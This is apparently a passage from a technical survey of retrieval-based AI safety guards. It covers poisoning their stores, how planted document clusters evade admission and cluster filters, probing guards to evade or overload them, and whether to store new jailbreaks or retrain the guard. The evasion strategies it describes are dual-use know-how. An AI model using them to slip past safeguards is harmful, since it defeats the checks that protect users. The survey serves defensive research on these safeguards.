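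Of the experiments on other kinds of store, this one most resembles a labelled safety store such as Class-RAG's, since a model uses labelled neighbours to choose a label. But the detector was poor to begin with. A conventional classifier, XGBoost, scored 0.678 on the same traffic. A language model probably has little information about such traffic and has to depend on the examples, whereas a safety guard can already recognise some harmful content. The relabelled entries would therefore probably do less damage in a safeguard. The F1 score also can't stand in for an ASR, because it doesn't give the share of attacks that the system classified as harmless.

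Most of the defence's effect came from a consistency check. It compares an entry's embedding with the average embedding for each label, and lowers the entry's rank if it is closer to the average of a different label. The check is suited to catching relabelled attacks because their embeddings are still close to those of other attacks.

The same check could do harm in a safety store. The most useful safe examples are those that resemble attacks, because they stop the guard from refusing similar harmless requests. Close pairs with opposite labels can be common, as in ADRAG's hate-speech data, so a check that treats them as suspicious would rank many honest examples lower and probably raise the FRR.

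Apurba and colleagues also tested planted instructions, meaning text inside an entry that tells the model how to classify the traffic. The instruction changed the label in 35% to 55% of cases when the model read that entry alone, and in 0.6% to 2.4% when it also read four clean examples. A guard that reads several entries may therefore be fairly resistant to one malicious entry, though a group of them could be more effective.

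Their defence looks for wording typical of such instructions and moves those entries down the ranking. With one obvious instruction, the defence lowered the F1 score from 0.230 to 0.185 because it also reordered the clean examples. Stored jailbreaks contain a lot of similar wording, so the same filter could demote much of a clean safety store.

### Checking entries when they arrive

Ideally, an operator would stop false entries before they reach the store. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) argue that automatic checks at this stage can't stop a coordinated attack. They tested ordinary document retrieval, using 100,000 documents and a search that returned ten.

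The original check aims to keep out hubs by comparing each new document with 5,570 sample queries and rejecting it if it would rank highly for too many of them. An attacker can evade the check by adding several documents that each look ordinary but all lie close to one target question. Ten such documents took nearly all of the top ten search results. In a complete question-answering system, the language model repeated the attacker's false claim for 88% of the target questions, compared with none without the attack.

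Ten documents would also be enough in a much larger collection, because they compete only with documents near the target question. The share of a store that an attacker controls can therefore be a poor measure of the risk.

Comparing new documents with each other catches a crude attack, because the planted documents are unusually similar. When the attacker varied them more, the attacker still controlled about 4.5 of the ten places despite two such checks combined. Stricter checks helped only once they also flagged every legitimate batch of documents about a single topic.

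Pathak and Sharma then trained a classifier on every measurement such a check could make, using thousands of examples. It easily separated planted batches from ordinary ones, but not from legitimate batches about equally unusual subjects. With the false-positive rate set at 1% for a realistic mixture of uploads, it caught 4.2% of the attacks and flagged 3.8% of the unusual legitimate batches.

A general limit explains this:

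share of attacks caught − share of legitimate batches flagged ≤ D

Here D is the total variation distance, which measures how differently legitimate and attack batches are distributed. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If D were 0.05, any check that flags 1% of legitimate batches could catch at most 6% of attacks. The proof gives the limit for any value of D, but the evidence that D is close to zero for these attacks is experimental. Similar attacks also worked with five embedding models and on a second collection of documents.

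The limit applies only to checks that use the embeddings of new documents and a fixed set of sample queries, not to checks of who sent a document or what its text says. The result is therefore less discouraging for a safety store. A reviewer may be unable to tell whether a planted claim in a document is true, but can often see that a prompt labelled "safe" is a jailbreak. Safety stores may also receive few enough new entries for people to read them. The limit would matter more for an operator who imports large public datasets and checks them only with automatic filters of this kind.

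If a store runs on several servers and each server compares only the entries it receives, an attacker can also evade the check by sending each entry in a group to a different server. The check therefore needs to compare all recent additions across the servers.

### Checking entries when the search returns them

Once the system is in use, the operator can also see which entries users' requests retrieve. Pathak and Sharma built a detector that checks whether a query's results are mostly recent additions that hardly any other queries retrieve. Planted documents may appear only for the queries they target, whereas documents on a legitimate new topic should appear for many different questions.

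Pathak and Sharma tested 300 attacks alongside 300 legitimate new batches. This detector caught all the attacks at the same 1% false-positive rate, but the comparison with 4.2% is a little unfair because the attacks had not been adapted to the new detector. They acknowledge that an attacker could choose a popular question, add the documents slowly, or send extra queries to make the demand look real.

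Neither of the detector's signals would work as well in a safety store. Someone who wants to cause refusals would probably choose a common topic, so many ordinary requests would retrieve the planted entries and the detector might miss them. Legitimate entries about a new jailbreak are also recent, and only the few people using that jailbreak may retrieve them, so the detector could easily flag them as poison. The detector would probably be more useful for alerting a reviewer than for removing entries automatically.

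Another approach tests how each retrieved document affects the answer. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) has a language model answer once with all the retrieved documents, then once more for each document with that document left out. It removes the document whose absence changes the answer most or makes the model more certain. Measured attack success fell to zero, but the attacks were false passages written by a language model and not optimised against the defence.

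With five documents, this takes six runs of the model per request. If each run took 2.33 seconds, as MEMBRANE's faster version does, six would take about 14 seconds unless the server could process them together. The removal rule is also a poor fit for a guard. If one stored entry exposes a new attack, leaving it out changes the verdict from "refuse" to "allow", so the rule would tend to remove the most useful entry.

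### Filters that remove tight clusters

Several defences instead measure how similar the retrieved entries are to each other. Planted entries tend to form a tight cluster, because they have to be close to the target request for the search to return them and they usually support the same false claim.

Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, describe a filter called CoordGuard. For every pair of retrieved passages, it calculates

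link strength = similarity of the two passages × the lower of their similarities to the request

Suppose two planted passages have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and of 0.90 and 0.85 to the request. Their link strength is 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.81. For two ordinary passages with a similarity of 0.60 to each other, and of 0.80 and 0.70 to the request, the link strength is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. CoordGuard links the pairs that stand out from the rest of the results, scores each linked group, and removes the group with the highest score.

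In tests on questions from Natural Questions, the search returned five passages and the attacker had planted three. When the search returned at least one planted passage, the attack succeeded for 57.6% of questions without a defence and 16.7% with CoordGuard. But on clean data, CoordGuard reduced the share of questions that the system answered correctly from 32.8% to 19.2%. The filter compares pairs only with others in the same results, so it nearly always finds one that stands out, and it removed passages for 90% of clean questions.

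A milder version acts only when the cluster's score is unusually high. It kept clean accuracy at 31.5%, but 33.1% of attacks succeeded. The full check typically takes about 33 milliseconds, more than five times ADRAG's total latency, so it would be easier to add to a slow guard than to a fast one.

Voting among the retrieved passages cannot replace such a filter. In the same study, attacks succeeded against two defences based on agreement 22.8% of the time when the search returned one planted passage and 59.1% when it returned three. A safeguard that decides by voting among retrieved cases would probably be vulnerable in the same way.

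Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, use a similar filter but retrieve ten passages instead of five and first delete near-copies. They then group the rest and remove the most suspicious group of at least three, using the score

suspicion = similarity to the request × ln(group size + 1) / average distance from the group's centre

In one test on HotpotQA, retrieving ten passages without the filter left attack success at 74%, and the full system reduced it to 3%.

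Both teams also tested attackers who knew something about the defence. Attackers' success rate against CoordGuard rose from 18.0% to 21.9% when they chose passages that lowered its suspicion score, and to 29.0% when they used less coordinated passages. Against GuardRAG, an attacker who used the filter's feedback to choose passages succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without the defence. The filters still helped, but less than they did against uninformed attackers. Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises against the whole system at once.

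### Why honest safety stores may look poisoned

Cluster filters may conflict with the way some operators build safety stores. Both studies tested question answering, so this is an inference.

GuardRAG's filter could remove the examples that SCR needs. SCR deliberately stores 100 requests in the same disguise whenever a new attack appears. When someone uses that disguise, the search ideally returns four examples of it, all very similar to the request and to each other. If their similarity to the request is 0.9 and their average distance from the centre of the group is 0.2, GuardRAG would give them a suspicion score of 0.9 × 1.61 / 0.2 = 7.2 and remove them. Three loosely related entries with a similarity of 0.8 and an average distance of 0.6 would score only 1.8.

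If so, the better an operator covers an attack, the more likely the filter is to remove the matching examples when someone uses that attack. Removing them could undo most of SCR's improvement against an attack such as Skeleton Key.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Jiao and colleagues, who added harmless passages that reworded the correct evidence. GuardRAG removed 35.6% of harmless passages, and accuracy fell from 90% on the original clean data to 72%. When they added near-identical copies instead, accuracy stayed at 90%, because GuardRAG first deleted the extras and kept one of each.

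An operator could therefore remove near-duplicates before adding entries to the store. MEMBRANE and Class-RAG already do something similar, so the conflict should be smaller for them. SCR, however, needs several examples of each attack, so removing too many could make its search less reliable.

Keeping one member of each suspicious cluster at search time seems less promising. Li and colleagues tried this, along with refilling the empty places from further down the ranking, and attack success rose to between 45% and 49% because these methods kept poisoned entries or brought them back. It might be better to combine the cluster filter with provenance and remove only clusters of unchecked entries. The store would then still cover attacks with many checked examples, and a sudden group of similar reports from unknown users would not affect decisions until someone had reviewed it.

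### Attackers who only send requests

Most attackers can't change the store, so they have to find wordings that the search or the guard will miss. The altered spellings in Class-RAG's tests could disrupt the search even though nobody designed them to get past the guard. The attacks on MEMBRANE were more sophisticated, but Choi and colleagues developed them against the protected model, not the guard. An attacker who can see the guard's refusals and try again should succeed more often.

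A fair test would give the attacker a description of the safeguard, the embedding model and a fixed number of attempts. It should report the ASR after different numbers of attempts, because a low rate for a single attempt can be misleading. If each new wording independently has a 5% chance of success, then

chance of success within 20 attempts = 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

Real attempts aren't independent, so the test has to measure this directly. It should also measure the FRR at the same settings and include a run with the store switched off, to show how much the store adds to the guard's own ability.

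Leaked information about the store can make evasion easier. Each response from a threshold filter reveals whether the request was close enough to a stored attack to trigger the filter, and many responses together may reveal which attacks the store covers. If only suspicious requests go to a slower guard, response times can also reveal which requests looked suspicious. In SCR, the retrieved examples are in the protected model's prompt, so the model might repeat them to the user.

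The harm from a leak depends on what the store contains. A leaked refusal does little damage by itself, while user reports may contain private information. GuardrailAgent's store of harmful answers would be worse to leak than either. To test for leakage, researchers could give an attacker pairs of similar attacks, with only one of each pair in the store, and measure how often the attacker identifies the stored one after a fixed number of requests, compared with 50% for guessing. They could then measure how much knowing which attacks are stored raises the attack success rate.

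An attacker can overload a slow guard with few requests. MEMBRANE's full system takes 12.89 seconds per request, so five requests a minute would keep one copy permanently busy. In the cascade described earlier, a request that reaches the slow guard takes as much time as 466 that stop at the 5 ms filter. An attacker could therefore send requests that look suspicious enough to need the slow check. Even if the guard refused them all, other users' requests would start to time out. Limiting each account's total checking time would help more than limiting its number of requests, though an attacker with many accounts could get around either limit.

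MEMBRANE's store holds at most 200 entries, so an attacker who influences its updates might fill it with useless strategies and delay entries about real attacks. Kumar and colleagues describe a related attack on document search, in which a flood of irrelevant passages pushes out the useful ones, but they don't try to defend against it. A test of overload should mix ordinary traffic with the requests that take longest to check, and report waiting times, FRR and ASR for everyone else's requests during the attack.

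## Storing new attacks or retraining the guard

An operator who learns of a new attack can add it to the safety store or retrain the guard to recognise it. A retrained guard doesn't need to search a store when a request arrives, so there is no search delay and no store for attackers to fill or probe. But retraining takes longer than adding an entry to the store, and it can change the guard's decisions on unrelated requests.

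### Turning one example into many

*Rapid Response* compared the two approaches in November 2024. Peng and colleagues simulated six new attacks, including PAIR, ReNeLLM and Skeleton Key, and gave each defence as little as one successful example of each. They then had a language model multiply these examples, which they call "proliferation":

1. Llama-3.1-70B reads an observed jailbreak and summarises its strategy.
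2. It writes a jailbreak that uses the same strategy to make a different harmful request.
3. The system makes 1,000 such attempts for each strategy, spread evenly over many harmful requests.

Proliferation needs only an example to imitate, while SCR's method requires the operator to apply the attack to other requests. However, many of the imitations fail. In one published failure, the model was supposed to write a disguised request for bomb instructions but instead asked how to make a device that warns a community of an emergency. Peng and colleagues describe no filter for such failures. If an operator stored that request as an attack, it could cause wrongful refusals.

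The study tested five defences that use these examples. One is the retrieval version described earlier, which adds the five closest jailbreaks to the prompt of a guard, Llama Guard 2. Another fine-tunes the same guard on 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and an equal number of ordinary requests. It uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Of the other three, one blocks text patterns, one classifies embeddings with a simple statistical model, and one adds a safety reminder to the request.

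Fine-tuning worked best. After one example of each attack, it cut the ASR by an average of 99.6% on new uses of the same attacks and 93.6% on altered versions across three protected models. In the altered versions, for example, Morse code replaced simpler codes, and ReNeLLM hid its request in a paragraph instead of a table or a program. The retrieval guard stopped fewer attacks than the fine-tuned one, but altered versions weakened it less than they weakened the text patterns or the embedding classifier.

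Much of this success comes from the generated examples. When Peng and colleagues trained the guard only on the observed examples, 12% of attacks got through. With 1,000 attempts to generate examples for each strategy, 1.3% did. They repeated the observed examples until both training sets were the same size, so the improvement must come from the greater variety.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to retrieval. Llama Guard 2 had not been trained to use retrieved examples, unlike the guards in Meta's Class-RAG and Apple's ADRAG. The retrieved examples were also all attacks, while half of the fine-tuning data was harmless. The study is good evidence that retraining works, but weaker evidence that retrieval must do worse.

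Fine-tuning also raised false refusals the least. After training, Peng and colleagues adjusted the guard's threshold so that the system would refuse about as many ordinary requests as before. These requests came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The guard had also trained on WildChat, which they acknowledge probably helped. They had filtered out inappropriate conversations, so the test provides little evidence of how often the system refuses harmless requests that resemble attacks.

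### Retraining in a commercial product

Sangfor, a technology company in Shenzhen, retrains a guard with 1.7 billion parameters whenever its staff confirm a new threat. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how each round works:

1. Staff write a description of the threat and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about 2 hours.
2. Language models generate about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless, in about 5 hours.
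3. Other automated steps check the labels and choose which examples to keep, in about 3 hours.
4. The system trains a new guard in about 6 hours on eight H100 graphics processors, then tests it.

This adds up to 16 hours. Two of the six published rounds needed another training stage, which took about 8 more hours. Sangfor's staff previously spent 40 to 90 hours on each threat.

The harmless examples are designed to be difficult. If the threat is a new disguise, the system puts harmless requests into the same disguise, so that the guard doesn't learn to refuse the disguise itself. If the threat is a new topic, such as help with gambling, the harmless examples cover the same topic. One such example is a question about how banks can detect illegal flows of money.

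In step 3, the current guard classifies each example eight times. The system keeps every example that the guard gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some easy ones, for a total of 2,000 to 2,800. A guard trained without the easy examples missed 10.1% of harmful gambling requests and wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless ones. Including them lowered these rates to 1.1% and 1.5%.

The table shows F1 for the harmful class, calculated from precision and recall.

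| Threat, in order of training | Original guard | Just before its own round | Just after | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
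| Requests written as equations | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

(F1 out of 100.)

Every round fixed the threat it targeted, and no threat's score later fell more than 1.5 points below its level right after that round. The average score on six general safety benchmarks rose from 85.3 to 86.8.

Retraining also reduced wrongful refusals. The original guard caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests but wrongly flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. After the role-play round of retraining, it caught 97.7% and wrongly flagged 1.7%. Such a change might be hard to achieve by updating a store, judging by Class-RAG's experiment with reversed labels.

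The test sets come from Sangfor's own traffic and include cases that its guard had got wrong, so the original scores probably look worse than the guard's ordinary performance. Ming and colleagues therefore also tested three published attacks that were not in the training data. These tests contain only harmful prompts, so precision is always 1 and

share of attacks caught = F1 / (2 − F1)

The share of attacks the guard missed fell from 44% to 14% for LogicBreak, which writes requests in symbolic logic, from 40% to 11% for an attack in classical Chinese, and from 30% to 6% for DeepInception, which uses nested stories. These are large improvements, but the miss rates are higher than the F1 scores might suggest. For LogicBreak, the final F1 of 0.924 means that the guard caught 85.8% of attacks.

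Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that generate examples handle such languages badly, and the attack went to Sangfor's staff after two failed rounds.

### Using search to find gaps

Sangfor's system also uses nearest-neighbour search, but to find requests that the training data doesn't cover. It gives each request a novelty score:

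novelty = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the ten closest training examples

A request's score is one minus its average similarity to the ten closest examples, so an average of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1. The system also scores each training example against the rest, and it flags a request that scores higher than 99% of them.

About one in a hundred requests should exceed this threshold even if traffic looks just like the training data. A service with a million requests a day would therefore flag about 10,000 unnecessarily. The system groups similar requests and sends staff only groups of at least 30. This makes the review manageable, but a rare attack may never form a large enough group.

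The search doesn't have to finish before the user gets an answer, so its speed matters much less than in a retrieval-based safeguard. But it only supplements human reports. Ming and colleagues say that new harmful topics are discovered mainly when customers notice them, and they don't report how many the search found.

Retraining can't fix a weakness that goes undetected. AdaptiveGuard, a rival system in the same tests, retrains only when a detector flags unusual prompts. The detector never flagged the false claims about territory because they looked like ordinary text, and AdaptiveGuard's F1 on them was 18.8.

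### A store and a retrained guard with the same data

Choi and colleagues compared MEMBRANE with fine-tuning in an appendix. They used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B, MEMBRANE's guard model, on the same interactions that MEMBRANE used to build its store. Each run drew these interactions from five attacks and tested on the sixth, with each attack left out in turn.

| Guard | ASR on the new attack | FRR | F1 |
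|---|---|---|---|
| MEMBRANE, store fixed | 23.5% | 3.4% | 84.8 |
| MEMBRANE, still learning | 12.7% | 4.5% | 90.9 |
| Fine-tuned guard | 0.9% | 17.5–20.4% | 88.9 |

(HarmBench, averaged over the six attacks. The FRR range covers individual attacks. F1 is the combined score that weights the two error rates equally.)

In the main result, MEMBRANE scored 90.9 and the fine-tuned guard 88.9, but MEMBRANE was learning from the new attack during the test, while the fine-tuned guard never trained on it. The fixed store had the same data as the fine-tuned guard and scored four points lower. Choi and colleagues say the ranking changes with the type of test, which implies that fine-tuning did better on familiar attacks.

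Fine-tuning achieved its low ASR mostly by making the guard refuse more of everything. If one request in a thousand were harmful, the fine-tuned guard would wrongly refuse over 1,000 more harmless requests than the learning store for each extra attack it stopped. The problem was worse on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, where the fine-tuned guard refused 52.5% of those in XSTest and 94.1% of those in OR-Bench-Hard. The same model refused far fewer of these prompts without fine-tuning, and fewer still with MEMBRANE's store.

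After retraining, Sangfor's guard had a much lower false refusal rate than Choi and colleagues' guard, probably because of the training data. Choi and colleagues trained on a small set of attacks and their harmless counterparts. Sangfor used thousands of new examples, including harmless requests disguised in the same way as the attacks, and kept its earlier data in the training set. Peng and colleagues also adjusted the threshold after training, a step that Choi and colleagues don't mention. Choi and colleagues' result is a good reason not to fine-tune a guard hastily on a few recent attacks, but it doesn't show that careful retraining causes as many false refusals.

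### Whether stored attacks generalise

Ming and colleagues claim that safeguards that store attacks "generalize weakly" to variants. They cite MEMBRANE and SafeHarbor but don't test either.

The claim is mostly right for stores that hold the text of past attacks. The retrieval version of *Rapid Response* missed most of the reworded attacks in Xiang and colleagues' tests. Raw past requests also helped MEMBRANE's guard much less than structured entries did.

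The claim is too broad, because stores of attack strategies do better. Xiang and colleagues' own system stopped nearly all of the same reworded attacks, and MEMBRANE's entries helped against attacks missing from its store on HarmBench, though not on AgentHarm.

Retraining has the same weakness when a threat is really new. The second column of Sangfor's table shows how much earlier rounds helped with threats the guard hadn't trained on yet. For the last five threats, they raised the score by only about 7 points on average, and every score was still far below the 95 that Sangfor normally requires before release. Five rounds on other threats raised the score on requests written as equations from 58.0 to 68.7, and the round on that threat then raised it to 97.0.

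For variants of a known attack, the evidence for retraining is stronger, because *Rapid Response* and Sangfor's tests on published attacks both found large reductions. But no study has compared a carefully retrained guard with a store of strategies on the same variants.

### What each approach costs

| | Adding to the store | Retraining the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Time to protection after someone confirms the attack | Minutes to hours for Class-RAG | 16 to 24 hours at Sangfor, plus release review |
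| Extra work for each request | Embedding, search and usually a longer prompt | None |
| Effect on other decisions | Mostly limited to requests that retrieve the new entry | Can change any decision |
| Finding the cause of a wrongful refusal | Staff can read the retrieved entries | Staff can't trace it to one training example |
| Removing a bad example | Delete the entry | Return to an older guard or train again without it |

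The times in the top row are counted from when someone notices the attack, and noticing it may take much longer than the update. Peng and colleagues point out that a quick response is not enough if a single harmful answer could cause serious damage. This limit applies both to storing new attacks and to retraining.

Chen and colleagues, who developed SCR, argue that repeated fine-tuning is expensive and risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses older abilities as it learns new ones. They also say an operator might have to fine-tune several models, although *Rapid Response* fine-tunes a separate guard, which can protect several models at once. Forgetting is the more serious concern, because Peng and colleagues didn't test whether their guard still blocked the harmful content it had blocked before fine-tuning.

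Sangfor limits forgetting by training each new guard from the same base model on all the examples it has kept. Staff can undo the latest round by going back to the previous guard. A bad example from several rounds ago is harder to remove because every later guard has trained on it. Staff would have to delete it from the data and train again, which takes about 6 hours.

The training data also grows. The original guard was trained on about 200,000 records. At 15 threats every two months, with 2,000 to 2,800 examples each, Sangfor would add 180,000 to 252,000 records in a year. Training time would then roughly double if each round used all the old and new records. A growing collection therefore adds computation with retraining too, but only once per round instead of on every request.

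A small service would probably use less computation by storing new attacks than by retraining the guard, but with enough traffic retraining uses less. Suppose that retrieval adds 10 ms of graphics-processor time to each request. Sangfor's training took 6 hours on eight processors, or 172,800 processor-seconds, which equals the time retrieval would add over 17.3 million requests. If a new threat appeared every four days, retraining for each one would use less computation than retrieval only above about 50 requests per second. Generating and checking the examples would raise that threshold, while training on several threats at once would lower it.

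### Storing first and retraining later

An operator could use both approaches, with the store providing protection until retraining catches up. No published study tests this full sequence, so what follows is an inference from the separate results:

1. When someone confirms a new attack, the operator adds entries for it to the store.
2. The system generates more examples, including harmless ones in the same disguise, and retrains the guard.
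3. The operator tests the new guard with the entries for that attack switched off.
4. If the guard does well without them, the operator moves the entries to an archive that the search doesn't cover.

Retiring entries could keep the store very small. Little's law applies here as well as to queues:

average number of entries = entries added per day × days each entry stays

If an operator adds 100 entries per attack, as SCR does, and a new attack appears every four days, the store gains 25 entries a day. If none were retired, it would hold 9,125 after a year. If each entry stayed for a week, it would hold about 175. If retraining failed for one attack in 15, as at Sangfor, the entries for those attacks might have to stay, which would add about 600 a year.

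A smaller store would be easier to search and check, and it should cause fewer false matches. But the test in step 3 has to be strict and should include altered versions of the attack and harmless requests that resemble it, because an entry may prevent wrongful refusals as well as block attacks. MEMBRANE's entries do both, and an entry about a general strategy may also help against attacks that the retrained guard doesn't recognise. The operator should repeat the test after each later round and restore the archived entries if performance falls.

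Retraining could also make a poisoned entry harder to remove. While a false entry is only in the store, staff can end its effect by deleting it. Once the guard has trained on the entry, deleting it doesn't remove its effect on the guard until the next training run. Partly for this reason, Sangfor has a person confirm each threat before training. An operator who combines the two approaches should check entries before training on them, even if they are already active in the store, and record which version of the guard trained on each one.
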